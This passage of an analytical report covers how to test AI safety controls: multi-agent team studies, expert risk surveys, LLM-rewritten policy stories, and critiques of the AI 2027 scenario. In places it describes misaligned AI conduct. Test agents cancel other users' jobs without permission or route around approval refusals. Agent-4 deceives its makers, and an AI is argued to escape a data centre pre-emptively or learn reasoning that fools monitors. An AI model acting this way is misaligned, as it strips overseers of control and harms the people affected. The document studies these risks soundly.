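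The researchers then varied how the team worked. They gave it a group chat, had agents review one another's work, or had the manager write a safety document before dividing up the task. In another version, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file. The table shows the effect of some of these changes across the five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it |
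|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (may be chance) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 points | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |

Teams reliably matched single agents only when they had both the document and the lead. The lead alone worked well on three models but unevenly on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Reviews did not bring teams to the level of single agents, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

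To explain these results, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents, and this accounted for most of the difference in safety. Srinivasan and colleagues call the cause diffusion of responsibility, meaning each agent keeps to its own part and none looks after the whole program, which is a safety lead's job. The document barely affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, and probably worked by making them more cautious within their own parts.

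Their second software task was a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. The document and the lead together were again the most reliable measure, although Opus 4.6 teams stayed 8 points behind the single agent. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, after having the largest on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap than before, and consistently helped explain it only on Opus 4.7.

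### One shared agent or one for each user

The agents in those teams all worked towards the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for something they all need. They compared a single agent serving every user with a team that had one agent per user. They tested both arrangements in 77 scenarios, normally running each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

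The teams did worse than the shared agent in all four settings, even when their agents could message one another. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the shared agent. When programmers' agents competed to get software fixes into a release, teams achieved 81% and the shared agent 92%. In a fully booked clinic, where urgent patients gave their information over several calls, teams found a timely appointment and rebooked the displaced patient in 70.2% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the shared agent. In group food orders and travel bookings, the shared agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

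Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded less often when their agents could message one another directly (69.5%) than when they could not (81.0%). An author who added "the agents will coordinate" to a managed case, expecting this to help, would have been wrong about the direction of the effect here.

The most useful control also varied. In the computing scenarios, teams of four and eight with an added leader agent beat the shared agent when the leader was told to put the most valuable work first. In the food and travel scenarios, letting only a lead agent complete the order made almost no difference, because agents often placed an order before reading the others' messages, and a lead could do that too.

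### Rules for a fair test

A fair test changes only the control. Several of the measures that Srinivasan and colleagues tried also mentioned safety in the agents' instructions, which alone might have improved the score. They therefore also tested a single agent with two added sentences about its responsibility for safety, and compared the teams with the range between the single agent's scores with and without those sentences. The clinic study has a weakness here because only the teams received new instructions. These raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%, but the shared agent might have improved with them too.

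*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates two explanations for the effect of numbering agents. Groups of nine agents chose between resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number might help them spread out, or the presence of any number might change their behaviour. The researchers therefore compared groups whose agents had no number, the same number or different numbers. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs with no number, 5.12 with a shared number and 7.25 with different numbers. The differences between the numbers mattered, since the very similar measure of giving everyone the same number did worse than no measure.

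The test also needs repeated runs, because an AI agent can fail at a task once and succeed the next time with nothing changed. When Paliskara and colleagues reran food and travel scenarios that Opus 5 teams had failed, 45.5% succeeded without any new control, and 47.4% succeeded when only a lead agent could check out. An evaluator who looked only at results before and after the restriction would credit it with fixing almost half the failures, but the success rate was only about 2 points higher than without a new control, a difference that could be chance. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%, a gain of nearly 28 points.

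Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. If an agent gets through 30 runs without deleting anything, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, since an agent that fails that often has about a 5% chance of 30 clean runs. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be about 1%.

The testers should choose the outcome measure before they see any results, or they will be tempted to pick one that favours the control. They should also consider what a good score could hide. In the computing scenarios, runs in which agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission usually scored higher than the other runs because more valuable work got done, so grading only the total value would have rewarded the agents for interfering with those jobs.

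Whoever grades the runs should preferably not know which ones had the control. The AI model that read the sepsis transcripts had information about how well each program had performed, which could have led it to find carelessness in the bad runs. Srinivasan and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring a word-for-word quotation for every behaviour the model recorded.

Testers also have to count the legitimate work that a control blocks. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, but costs $4,000 per patient, four times the target. Similarly, an agent that cannot delete anything will never delete the appointment company's live database, but someone else will have to delete the test data.

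Finally, the report should include the measures that failed. Srinivasan and colleagues describe 12 changes to the sepsis team. If 12 useless measures each had a 5% chance of appearing to work, and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would appear to work. A reader who is told only about that one cannot allow for this. Reporting the failures could also keep a company from spending money on one of them, such as having agents review one another's work.

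### From the test to a real deployment

A simulation usually starts with the danger already present. Every sepsis team faced two goals it could not meet together, and Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios so that users would compete. The results therefore estimate how often a control works once trouble has begun, which belongs on a branch of an event tree. They do not estimate how often trouble begins. For the appointment company, a simulation could improve the estimate for approval failures but not the estimate of 0.5 attempts a year.

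The size of an effect may not carry over to another task or another model. With Mythos Preview, teams were nearly as safe as single agents on the news recommender but much less safe on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, whereas Paliskara and colleagues also found gaps with models from OpenAI and Alibaba. A company that changes its model or gives its agents a new kind of work should repeat the test.

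The cause of a failure is a better guide to whether a safety lead would help than the average result. A lead is likely to help where agents neglect problems outside their own part of the work, and much less likely where they act on old information. Someone must also be able to appoint the lead. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents belonging to different users often meet on shared systems that have no leader, and that there may be nobody with the authority to choose one.

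Large simulations are expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* just once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The appointment company could run a much smaller test because its question is narrower. It could copy its test system, add a fake live database and a token that can delete it, and give the agent the same repair job a few hundred times. Half the runs would have the approval rule switched on, with a script that refuses every request. The company could then count how often the rule catches an attempt to delete the fake database, how often it interrupts harmless work, and how often the agent finds another way after a refusal. The company has to test its engineers separately to learn whether a busy one would refuse a request.

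## How experts and readers judge the two versions

Testers can measure a control's effect in a simulation only if they can reproduce the incident. When the risk is too large or too far in the future to reproduce, researchers have instead asked people to judge the versions with and without controls. Some asked experts how much safer the world would be with more safeguards. Others showed ordinary readers a story about AI causing harm and the same story rewritten with a safeguard, then compared the ratings. The answers show what people believe about controls, but they also depend on how the researchers described each version.

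### Experts' estimates for 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to make the comparison. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

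For each risk, each expert distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments would keep their existing practices but add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

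The experts expected these efforts to reduce all 24 risks. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, with a median fall of 0.44. Moving 11 of an expert's 100 points from "catastrophic" to "negligible" would produce a fall of that size. Under business as usual, 18 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities (such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons), weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None fell below 5%.

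| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different mitigations, because the description of the managed case was a single sentence. One expert may have thought of voluntary tests by AI companies, and another of a licensing law with inspectors. The researchers kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have influenced the answers without meaning much even to experts. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore averages over whatever mitigations each expert had in mind, so nobody can attribute it to a particular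 policy, such as a licensing law.

They also warn that higher risks could fall further. A drop of 10 percentage points is possible for a risk that starts at 21.5% but not for one that starts at 8%. The larger falls may mean that experts consider those risks easier to reduce, that mitigations are already under way, or that the starting figures were higher. Comparing proportional falls removes part of this problem. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and competition both fell by about 10 points, but the fall for competition was a larger share of its starting figure. The comparison does not explain why the experts were more hopeful about competition.

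The drop from 18 risks to five depends on the 10% threshold, which the researchers chose only as a reference level. False information, for example, started at 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it may never have been above the threshold. Falling three points was enough to remove it from the count, while dangerous capabilities fell by more than nine points and remained in the count.

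The direction of the change was also predictable. Each expert judged both scenarios, and the second scenario stated that people would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, so an expert who expected no improvement would almost have had to reject the premise. The amount of improvement the experts expected and the amount of risk they thought would remain are more informative.

Those sizes are also uncertain. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a proven record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. If both estimates for dangerous capabilities were double the true values, the true fall would be from 10.75% to 6%. The proportional fall would be the same, but the mitigations would prevent only half as much risk as estimated. Saeri and colleagues also did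 not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost, so the results cannot be used to calculate a benefit-cost ratio.

### Stories rewritten under a new law

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) gave participants whole stories to compare. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write stories of about 300 words set in the United States in 2029, each showing one harm from AI in the news media. It then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU AI Act were in force. Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and to tell people about deepfakes and some AI-written news.

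The researchers started with 50 types of harm in ten groups and generated three pairs of stories for each type. Two researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm. They dropped 11 types, including discrimination, for which GPT-4 produced no suitable stories, possibly because of its content filters. That left 117 pairs. The 234 participants, all US residents, rated three pairs each, and six people rated each pair. They scored both versions from 1 to 5 on how severe the harm was, how plausible the story was, how many people such harm could affect, and how much it fell on vulnerable groups. Half saw the rewritten version first, and the order made no detectable difference.

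Average severity fell from 3.66 to 3.27, and the score for the number of people affected fell from 3.79 to 3.56. The effect on severity varied widely between types of harm:

| Type of harm | Severity before | Severity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 3.78 | 2.89 | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | 3.78 | 3.06 | −0.72 |
| Labour | 3.83 | 3.20 | −0.63 |
| Politics | 4.08 | 3.53 | −0.56 |
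| Well-being | 3.94 | 3.50 | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.44 | 3.09 | −0.36 |
| Media quality | 3.59 | 3.25 | −0.34 |
| Security | 3.67 | 3.56 | −0.11 (may be chance) |
| Social cohesion | 3.33 | 3.28 | −0.06 (may be chance) |
| Education | 3.42 | 3.37 | −0.05 (may be chance) |

One narrower type, media fatigue, became slightly more severe in the rewritten stories. The increase is plausible because labels give tired readers one more thing to take in, but it was so small that it could be due to chance.

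### Why a lower rating does not show that the law works

These ratings measure how bad each story seemed to its readers. They can't show whether Article 50 would reduce the harm, because each rewritten story already depicts how well it works. In one pair, a character called Mary feels trapped among partisan news stories. In the rewritten version, she notices the "AI-generated" labels, looks for articles by people with opposing views, and ends up in charge of her own opinions. The rewritten version's severity score was two points lower than the original's 4.67. In another pair, an AI journalist publishes false reports about the economy. The rewritten version labels them as AI-generated, but the main character trusts them because she believes humans review labelled articles.

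Both reactions are possible, and the value of labels depends on how common each one is. GPT-4 had no data on that. In its rewriting, it addressed the questions about noticing and acting that an author should ask about any control. The participants then rated the consequences.

Some results look odd when compared with the law. Severity fell most for copyright, which the text of Article 50 given to GPT-4 does not mention, and that result rests on only three pairs of stories. Labour came third, although a label does not stop a publisher from replacing its journalists. A label might help them if readers preferred articles by people, but that is an additional assumption. Participants seem to have had doubts too, since severity fell by 1.1 points for stories about changing job roles, but plausibility also fell, from 4.5 to 3.8. Across all the stories, plausibility barely changed, so an overall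 check would have missed this drop.

The rewriting instruction may have influenced the results in two opposite ways. GPT-4 had to rewrite the story "in light of the fact that" the law had been enacted, with no information about how well companies complied or whether anybody enforced it. This wording encourages a story in which something has changed. But GPT-4 also had to avoid introducing any possible resolutions to the harms, which should have kept the stories bleak. The two effects may not cancel out, and their balance could differ between types of harm.

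To check whether rewriting alone lowers severity, the model could rewrite the same stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on food labelling. If severity fell by 0.2 points in those versions, rewriting alone could account for about half of the average fall of 0.38. Any company that uses a language model to draft its managed case could run the same check.

Barnett and colleagues present the method as a cheap way to decide which policies deserve a proper trial, and it is reasonable for that purpose. The security result, for example, could lead an official to ask why labels seem to do so little against hacking.

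### What later work has added

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, the same group next asked readers to suggest the controls themselves (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025). They showed people the original stories for ten types of harm and asked who could prevent each one, and how. After removing duplicates and ideas that could not become policy, the researchers had 228 proposals, which a second group of people rated for agreement and priority. This method prevents an author from choosing an incident to suit a favourite remedy, but it gives no evidence that the proposals would work.

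Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, then tested combinations of these proposals. They also re-examined the 2024 ratings and found that agreement between raters averaged only 0.07, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If 0.07 is treated as the reliability of one person's rating, the average of six people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.31 by a standard formula. The 2024 ratings of any single story are therefore weak evidence. Averages for whole groups of stories are stronger evidence. Changes between versions are too, because a participant who rates everything harshly does so in both.

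To get better data, the researchers recruited 109 more people to rate 18 stories, which gave about 36 ratings per story. By the same formula, the reliability of those averages would be about 0.73. The researchers then looked for an AI model that could predict the average ratings. The best was OpenAI's o3-mini, whose ratings had a correlation with the human averages of 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. With the model, they could rate far more stories than they could have paid people to read.

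For political manipulation alone, the public had proposed 31 measures, which can form more than two billion combinations. A search program started with random combinations, kept and recombined those with the best scores, and repeated the process. The score was

score = α × perceived reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support,

where α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. The perceived reduction came from rewriting three stories under each combination, using nearly the same instructions as in 2024. The four authors estimated the costs, and ratings from the earlier survey supplied the public support.

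When only the reduction in harm counted, the best combinations contained 11 measures on average and lowered severity by 1.76 points. When all three parts counted equally, the best combination usually had a single measure and still lowered severity by 1.28 points, 73% as much. The first measure may account for most of the reduction, but the same pattern would appear if mentioning almost any new law made a grim story milder. The search also adds bias because it keeps the combinations with the best scores, some of which will have scored well only because the model happened to write a milder story.

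One published example shows how this could happen. In the original story, a journalist called Jenna has lost her job to an AI system. The new measures require publishers to strengthen the human element in journalism and limit their use of AI. In the rewritten story, the newspaper is warmer and more personal, and Jenna enjoys reading it over coffee, but she still doesn't work there. The story is much less sad, but the harm it was supposed to show, Jenna's unemployment, has hardly changed.

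Barnett and colleagues state that their ratings concern perceived, not actual, reductions in harm. When their search ignored cost estimates, 67% of the runs selected at least one measure that an author had judged legally or technically impossible. One was for social media companies to label every AI-generated post, which the researchers considered beyond current detection methods. A language model can easily write a story in which such labels exist and work, and so hide the fact that the measure may not be feasible.

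### How imagining an event changes its apparent likelihood

Readers of a paired scenario may judge its events more likely just because they have imagined them. John Carroll tested this effect in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, some participants imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner as more likely to win than the other group did. A second experiment, on a college football team's next season, had a similar result. Carroll's explanation was that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily, which leads people to judge it as more likely.

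Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended this to events in people's own lives in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982). People who imagined being arrested, or winning a prize, thought it more likely to happen to them. In another experiment, some householders heard about the benefits of cable television while others imagined enjoying them. About 47% of those who had imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about them. This resembles a managed case because the householders pictured a product working well for them.

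Later experiments broadly support the effect but show that it has limits. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, but less likely if they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Karl Szpunar and Daniel Schacter (2013) found that repeatedly imagining a future event made it seem more plausible if it was emotional but not if it was neutral. A story about a deleted database that leaves clinics in chaos could well make such an incident seem more likely, because it is easy to picture and upsetting, but a story about a slow loss of data quality might not.

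People can also judge an outcome more likely when it is described in more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a test at a 1982 conference of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations that year. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, but the average estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

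The additional event makes the scenario seem more probable because it gives a reason for the break in relations. This mistake, the conjunction fallacy, is less common when people think in frequencies, such as how many cases out of 100, though it does not always disappear. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about this, ran joint experiments in 2001 with Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter, and the error still appeared with some wordings.

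In the appointment company's managed case, "approval stops the deletion" is a broader claim than "an engineer sees on the screen that clinics are using the database, and refuses the command." If approval stops half of all attempts, and in a fifth of those cases the engineer notices that clinics are using the database, the detailed version happens in only 10% of attempts. But a board that reads the detailed version may rate the control as more reliable than a board that reads the broad claim, because the detail shows how the control would work.

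Errors in the two versions can compound, because a vivid unmanaged case makes the incident seem more frequent and a vivid managed case makes the control seem more reliable. Suppose the agent attempts a deletion 0.2 times a year and the control stops half the attempts, which prevents 0.1 deletions a year. If readers believe there are 0.4 attempts a year and the control stops 80% of them, they will expect it to prevent 0.32, more than three times the true number. Making both stories equally vivid does not correct this. It is safer to ask people to estimate the frequency of attempts and the control's failure rate before they read either story.

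### Closeness and support for spending

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much a story about one's own life changes opinions. Participants told an AI system about their circumstances, and it wrote the opening of a story in which some event affected them. They continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases they could accept or ignore. The researchers compared these participants with people who read a professionally written story on the same subject and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

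The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither experiment concerned an AI incident or included a managed version of the event. The table gives the effects in standard deviations of people's answers.

| Effect of co-writing | Science funding | Satellite security |
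|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading a story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (may be chance) | +0.67 |

Co-writing made each risk feel closer by almost the same amount, but it increased policy support much more for satellites than for science funding. If answers follow a bell curve, the average co-writer in the satellite experiment supported the policy more strongly than about 71% of the people who read a story. For science funding, the figure was about 56%.

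Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the differences in people's answers. The effects were also largest among people who knew little about the subject, although in the satellite experiment this pattern was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments measured support with different questions and neither varied how settled people's opinions were. If it is right, stories about AI incidents will most influence readers who have not yet thought about the subject, including many board members.

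Participants in the satellite experiment became more willing to pay for protection although the task gave them no evidence that it would work. Some of them noticed this, and about one in six complaints was that the story described personal disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how policy could prevent it. An unmanaged case shown alone can also raise support for a control without evidence that the control works, which is one reason to insist on seeing the managed case as well.

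The participants' comments also show that detail doesn't always convince. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. Some could picture the delay, while others thought it absurdly long. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Details help a story until readers reach one they reject, which in a paired scenario could discredit a sound control along with the story.

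### Readers who already know the subject

People who work on AI seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each one of four texts, including a vivid scenario about AI in the near future and an ordinary news article that did not mention catastrophe. Answers to nine statements about AI risk changed little after any of the texts, and the small shift towards greater concern could have been chance. One participant dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Only 87 people continued past the reading stage, or about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result fits the suggestion that stories have less influence on people with settled views.

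In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the United States hypothetical scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on reported incidents. In one, the user asks for a nut-free recipe and gets one that includes a cereal containing nuts. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as a developer's misuse of personal data. The scenarios had no managed versions, but the finding suggests that readers may undervalue controls that act early in a chain of causes. In the running example, readers can easily see the value of a backup once the database is gone, but they may be less impressed by the deletion of an old token months earlier, even though it might have prevented the whole incident.

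None of these experiments gave some readers only the unmanaged case and others the full pair, so they can't show what the second version adds to a reader's judgement. A company could test this by randomly dividing a hundred willing employees into four equal groups. One group would read the unmanaged case alone, one the usual pair, one a pair in which the control fails, and one a plain table of the estimated frequency, cost and failure rates. Everyone would then estimate how often the control works and say how much they would pay for it. If readers of the usual pair gave much higher figures than readers of the table, the company would know that its story was influencing people more than the evidence justified.

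## Why the version with controls can be too optimistic

People who write a managed case usually want the control adopted, so their mistakes tend to favour it. AI 2027, the best-known AI scenario with both a bad and a good ending, is useful to study because its writers have explained how they produced each ending, and critics have objected to both.

### The two endings of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025. It tells a single story until the autumn of 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI agents to help build the next, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person but is misaligned. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. After a leak to the press, a committee of company leaders and government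 officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, the committee fears losing to China and carries on after superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and soon nobody can stop it. The American and Chinese systems later combine into Consensus-1, which releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, outside researchers help confirm that it has been working against its makers, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company goes back to an older model and builds new systems that reason in readable English, so people can notice bad intentions. The US government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which protects its lead in the meantime. The United States later reaches a deal with China, and people stay in control, although a very small group holds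 most of the power.

The good ending depends on much more than the committee's decision. Agent-4 must not escape before the shutdown, and the researchers must find a safe design within months. The United States must keep its lead despite the delay, the deal with China must hold, and the few people in charge must use their enormous power decently.

AI 2027 includes a note on how its two endings were written. The race ending follows what seemed most plausible to its writers. The slowdown ending starts from the same decision but follows what they thought would be most likely to leave people in control. They do not endorse many of the actions in the slowdown ending, and they call its assumptions about technical alignment optimistic. The race ending is therefore close to a forecast, while the slowdown ending is a search for a way to succeed. A reader who treats the gap between them as the value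 of slowing down is comparing a likely failure with an unusually lucky success.

### Criticism of both endings

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the scenario in *Thoughts on AI 2027* soon after it appeared. Harms admires it but considers the race ending the only realistic path, and sees "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. He argues that Agent-4 would know the committee might shut it down, partly because it would have read AI 2027. It would therefore probably have escaped from its data centre as a precaution. Political leaders would treat misalignment as a management problem and ask for better oversight instead of a fundamentally different system. If one country went back to older models, the other would overtake it. If both paused, some developers would move to a third country, and both governments would probably continue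 the research in secret. Harms doesn't object to writing an "exercise in hope", as he calls it, and has written one himself, but he thinks the author should label it clearly.

Harms also criticises the method used for the whole scenario, which was to repeatedly imagine the most plausible next step. This leads to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take, because it leaves out wars, scandals and shortages. Each of these is unlikely, but at least one that matters will probably happen. The same method can make a weak control look perfect. If a control needs five independent parts to work, and each works 60% of the time, the most plausible next event is always that the part works. The control therefore succeeds in the story, but it would succeed in only about 8% of real incidents.

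Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, defended its detail in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and Lifland thinks it can be worth working out a specific hypothesis even if it is unlikely. That justifies using the story to explore a possibility, but not treating it as an estimate.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the opposite complaint in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the race ending makes the leading AI almost godlike while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet people in the same story have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect new viruses.

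Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, early warning to infected people by three, and stronger immune defences by one and a half. Together these give a factor of 18, which he rounds to a range of 10 to 20 and considers enough to stop even measles. That is true only near the top of the range, because each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. After a tenfold reduction, each case would still cause more than one new case. But Buterin's argument does not need a perfect defence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a reason not to try an attack that would probably fail in part.

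Buterin's alternative holds only if the hostile AI does not control local security forces, hack every country's defences at once, or persuade people that they need no protection. He calls these arguments speculative and accepts that many of the defences would be hard to install quickly in today's world. The scenario should still have explained why nobody installs them, for the same reason that Report 9 needed to account for people who stay at home during an epidemic.

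Harms and Buterin disagree about which ending is wrong, but either mistake would exaggerate the difference between the two endings. Read literally, the stories imply that slowing down reduces the chance of catastrophe from 100% to 0%. If the true figures were 70% without a slowdown and 40% with one, slowing down would still be extremely valuable, but it would reduce the risk by 30 percentage points instead of the 100 that the stories imply.

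### How the forecast has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures with actual events. In February 2026, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher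 only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of AI 2027.

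The scenario's timing now looks much more plausible than it did in February. This evidence supports the part of the story that both endings share, but it does not show that a committee would vote to stop or that researchers would find a safe design in time. The new forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, which makes it an unmanaged case. If the forecast is right, people who want the good ending have less time to prepare for it.

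### A hopeful scenario as a goal

The AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, in July 2026. In it, the US and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central proposal as a deal between the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly. The project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

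A hopeful scenario is legitimate as a goal if it is clearly labelled as one. It can show which conditions a plan requires, so that people can start working on them. If a deal depends on inspectors being able to check data centres, for example, governments can pay for the inspection technology before they agree on the deal. A plan that will probably fail can also be worth attempting if the alternatives are worse and failure would not make matters worse still.

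The story can't establish either of those conditions. It doesn't give the probability that governments will agree, or compare the plan with a more modest one. It also can't prove that the slowdown would cause the good outcome, because the writers chose the outcome first. Readers also worried about what would happen if the plan only partly worked. Plan A allows computing power to keep growing while it holds back better algorithms. If a much more efficient algorithm leaked during those years, it could have a larger effect than in a world with fewer chips. The plan includes measures to slow research on algorithms, so the worry is about how well those measures would work.

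A goal can become outdated as quickly as a baseline. Plan A assumed that, without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Four months later, its authors expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 and were calling for companies to pause first and for an international agreement to follow.

### How optimism gets into a managed case

An author can easily assume that a control will stay in working order because a document says the organisation has one. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle "fantasy documents". One of Clarke's cases is the oil industry's plan for tanker spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, which covered a spill of 200,000 barrels. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground there and spilled around 250,000. Under the plan, a response was due within five hours, but the barge that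 should have carried the clean-up equipment was out of service and reached the tanker more than 12 hours after the accident.

A working barge would not have made the plan succeed, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill of that size in open water. According to Clarke, many of the people who write such plans believe them, but the plans mainly serve to persuade regulators, the public and the organisation itself that somebody has the danger under control. Readers of a managed case can therefore ask whether anybody has ever done what it describes. The appointment company can test its new backup by restoring it, but nobody has shut down a misaligned AI that is better at research than its makers.

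A story also tends to assume that people will cooperate. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built up a vast programme to make them. The convention had no system of inspections. A treaty can survive some cheating if other countries can detect it. The Montreal Protocol bans CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. When emissions of the gas rose again after 2012, scientists noticed the change in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A story that relies on an agreement should therefore describe how the other parties would discover a breach and what they would do next.

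Sometimes the control works as designed but does not suit the failure. Clarke found that US Cold War planners justified schemes for evacuating cities before a nuclear attack by comparing them with hurricane evacuations. The comparison made an unknown task look familiar, although a hurricane does not choose its target or respond to the evacuation. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, people rely on reading the new systems' reasoning. Harms approves of keeping that reasoning readable, but warns that if developers begin to select the systems that seem safe, they may end up with systems that have learned to produce harmless-looking reasoning. The control would then miss the failure it was meant to catch.

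### When something else deserves the credit

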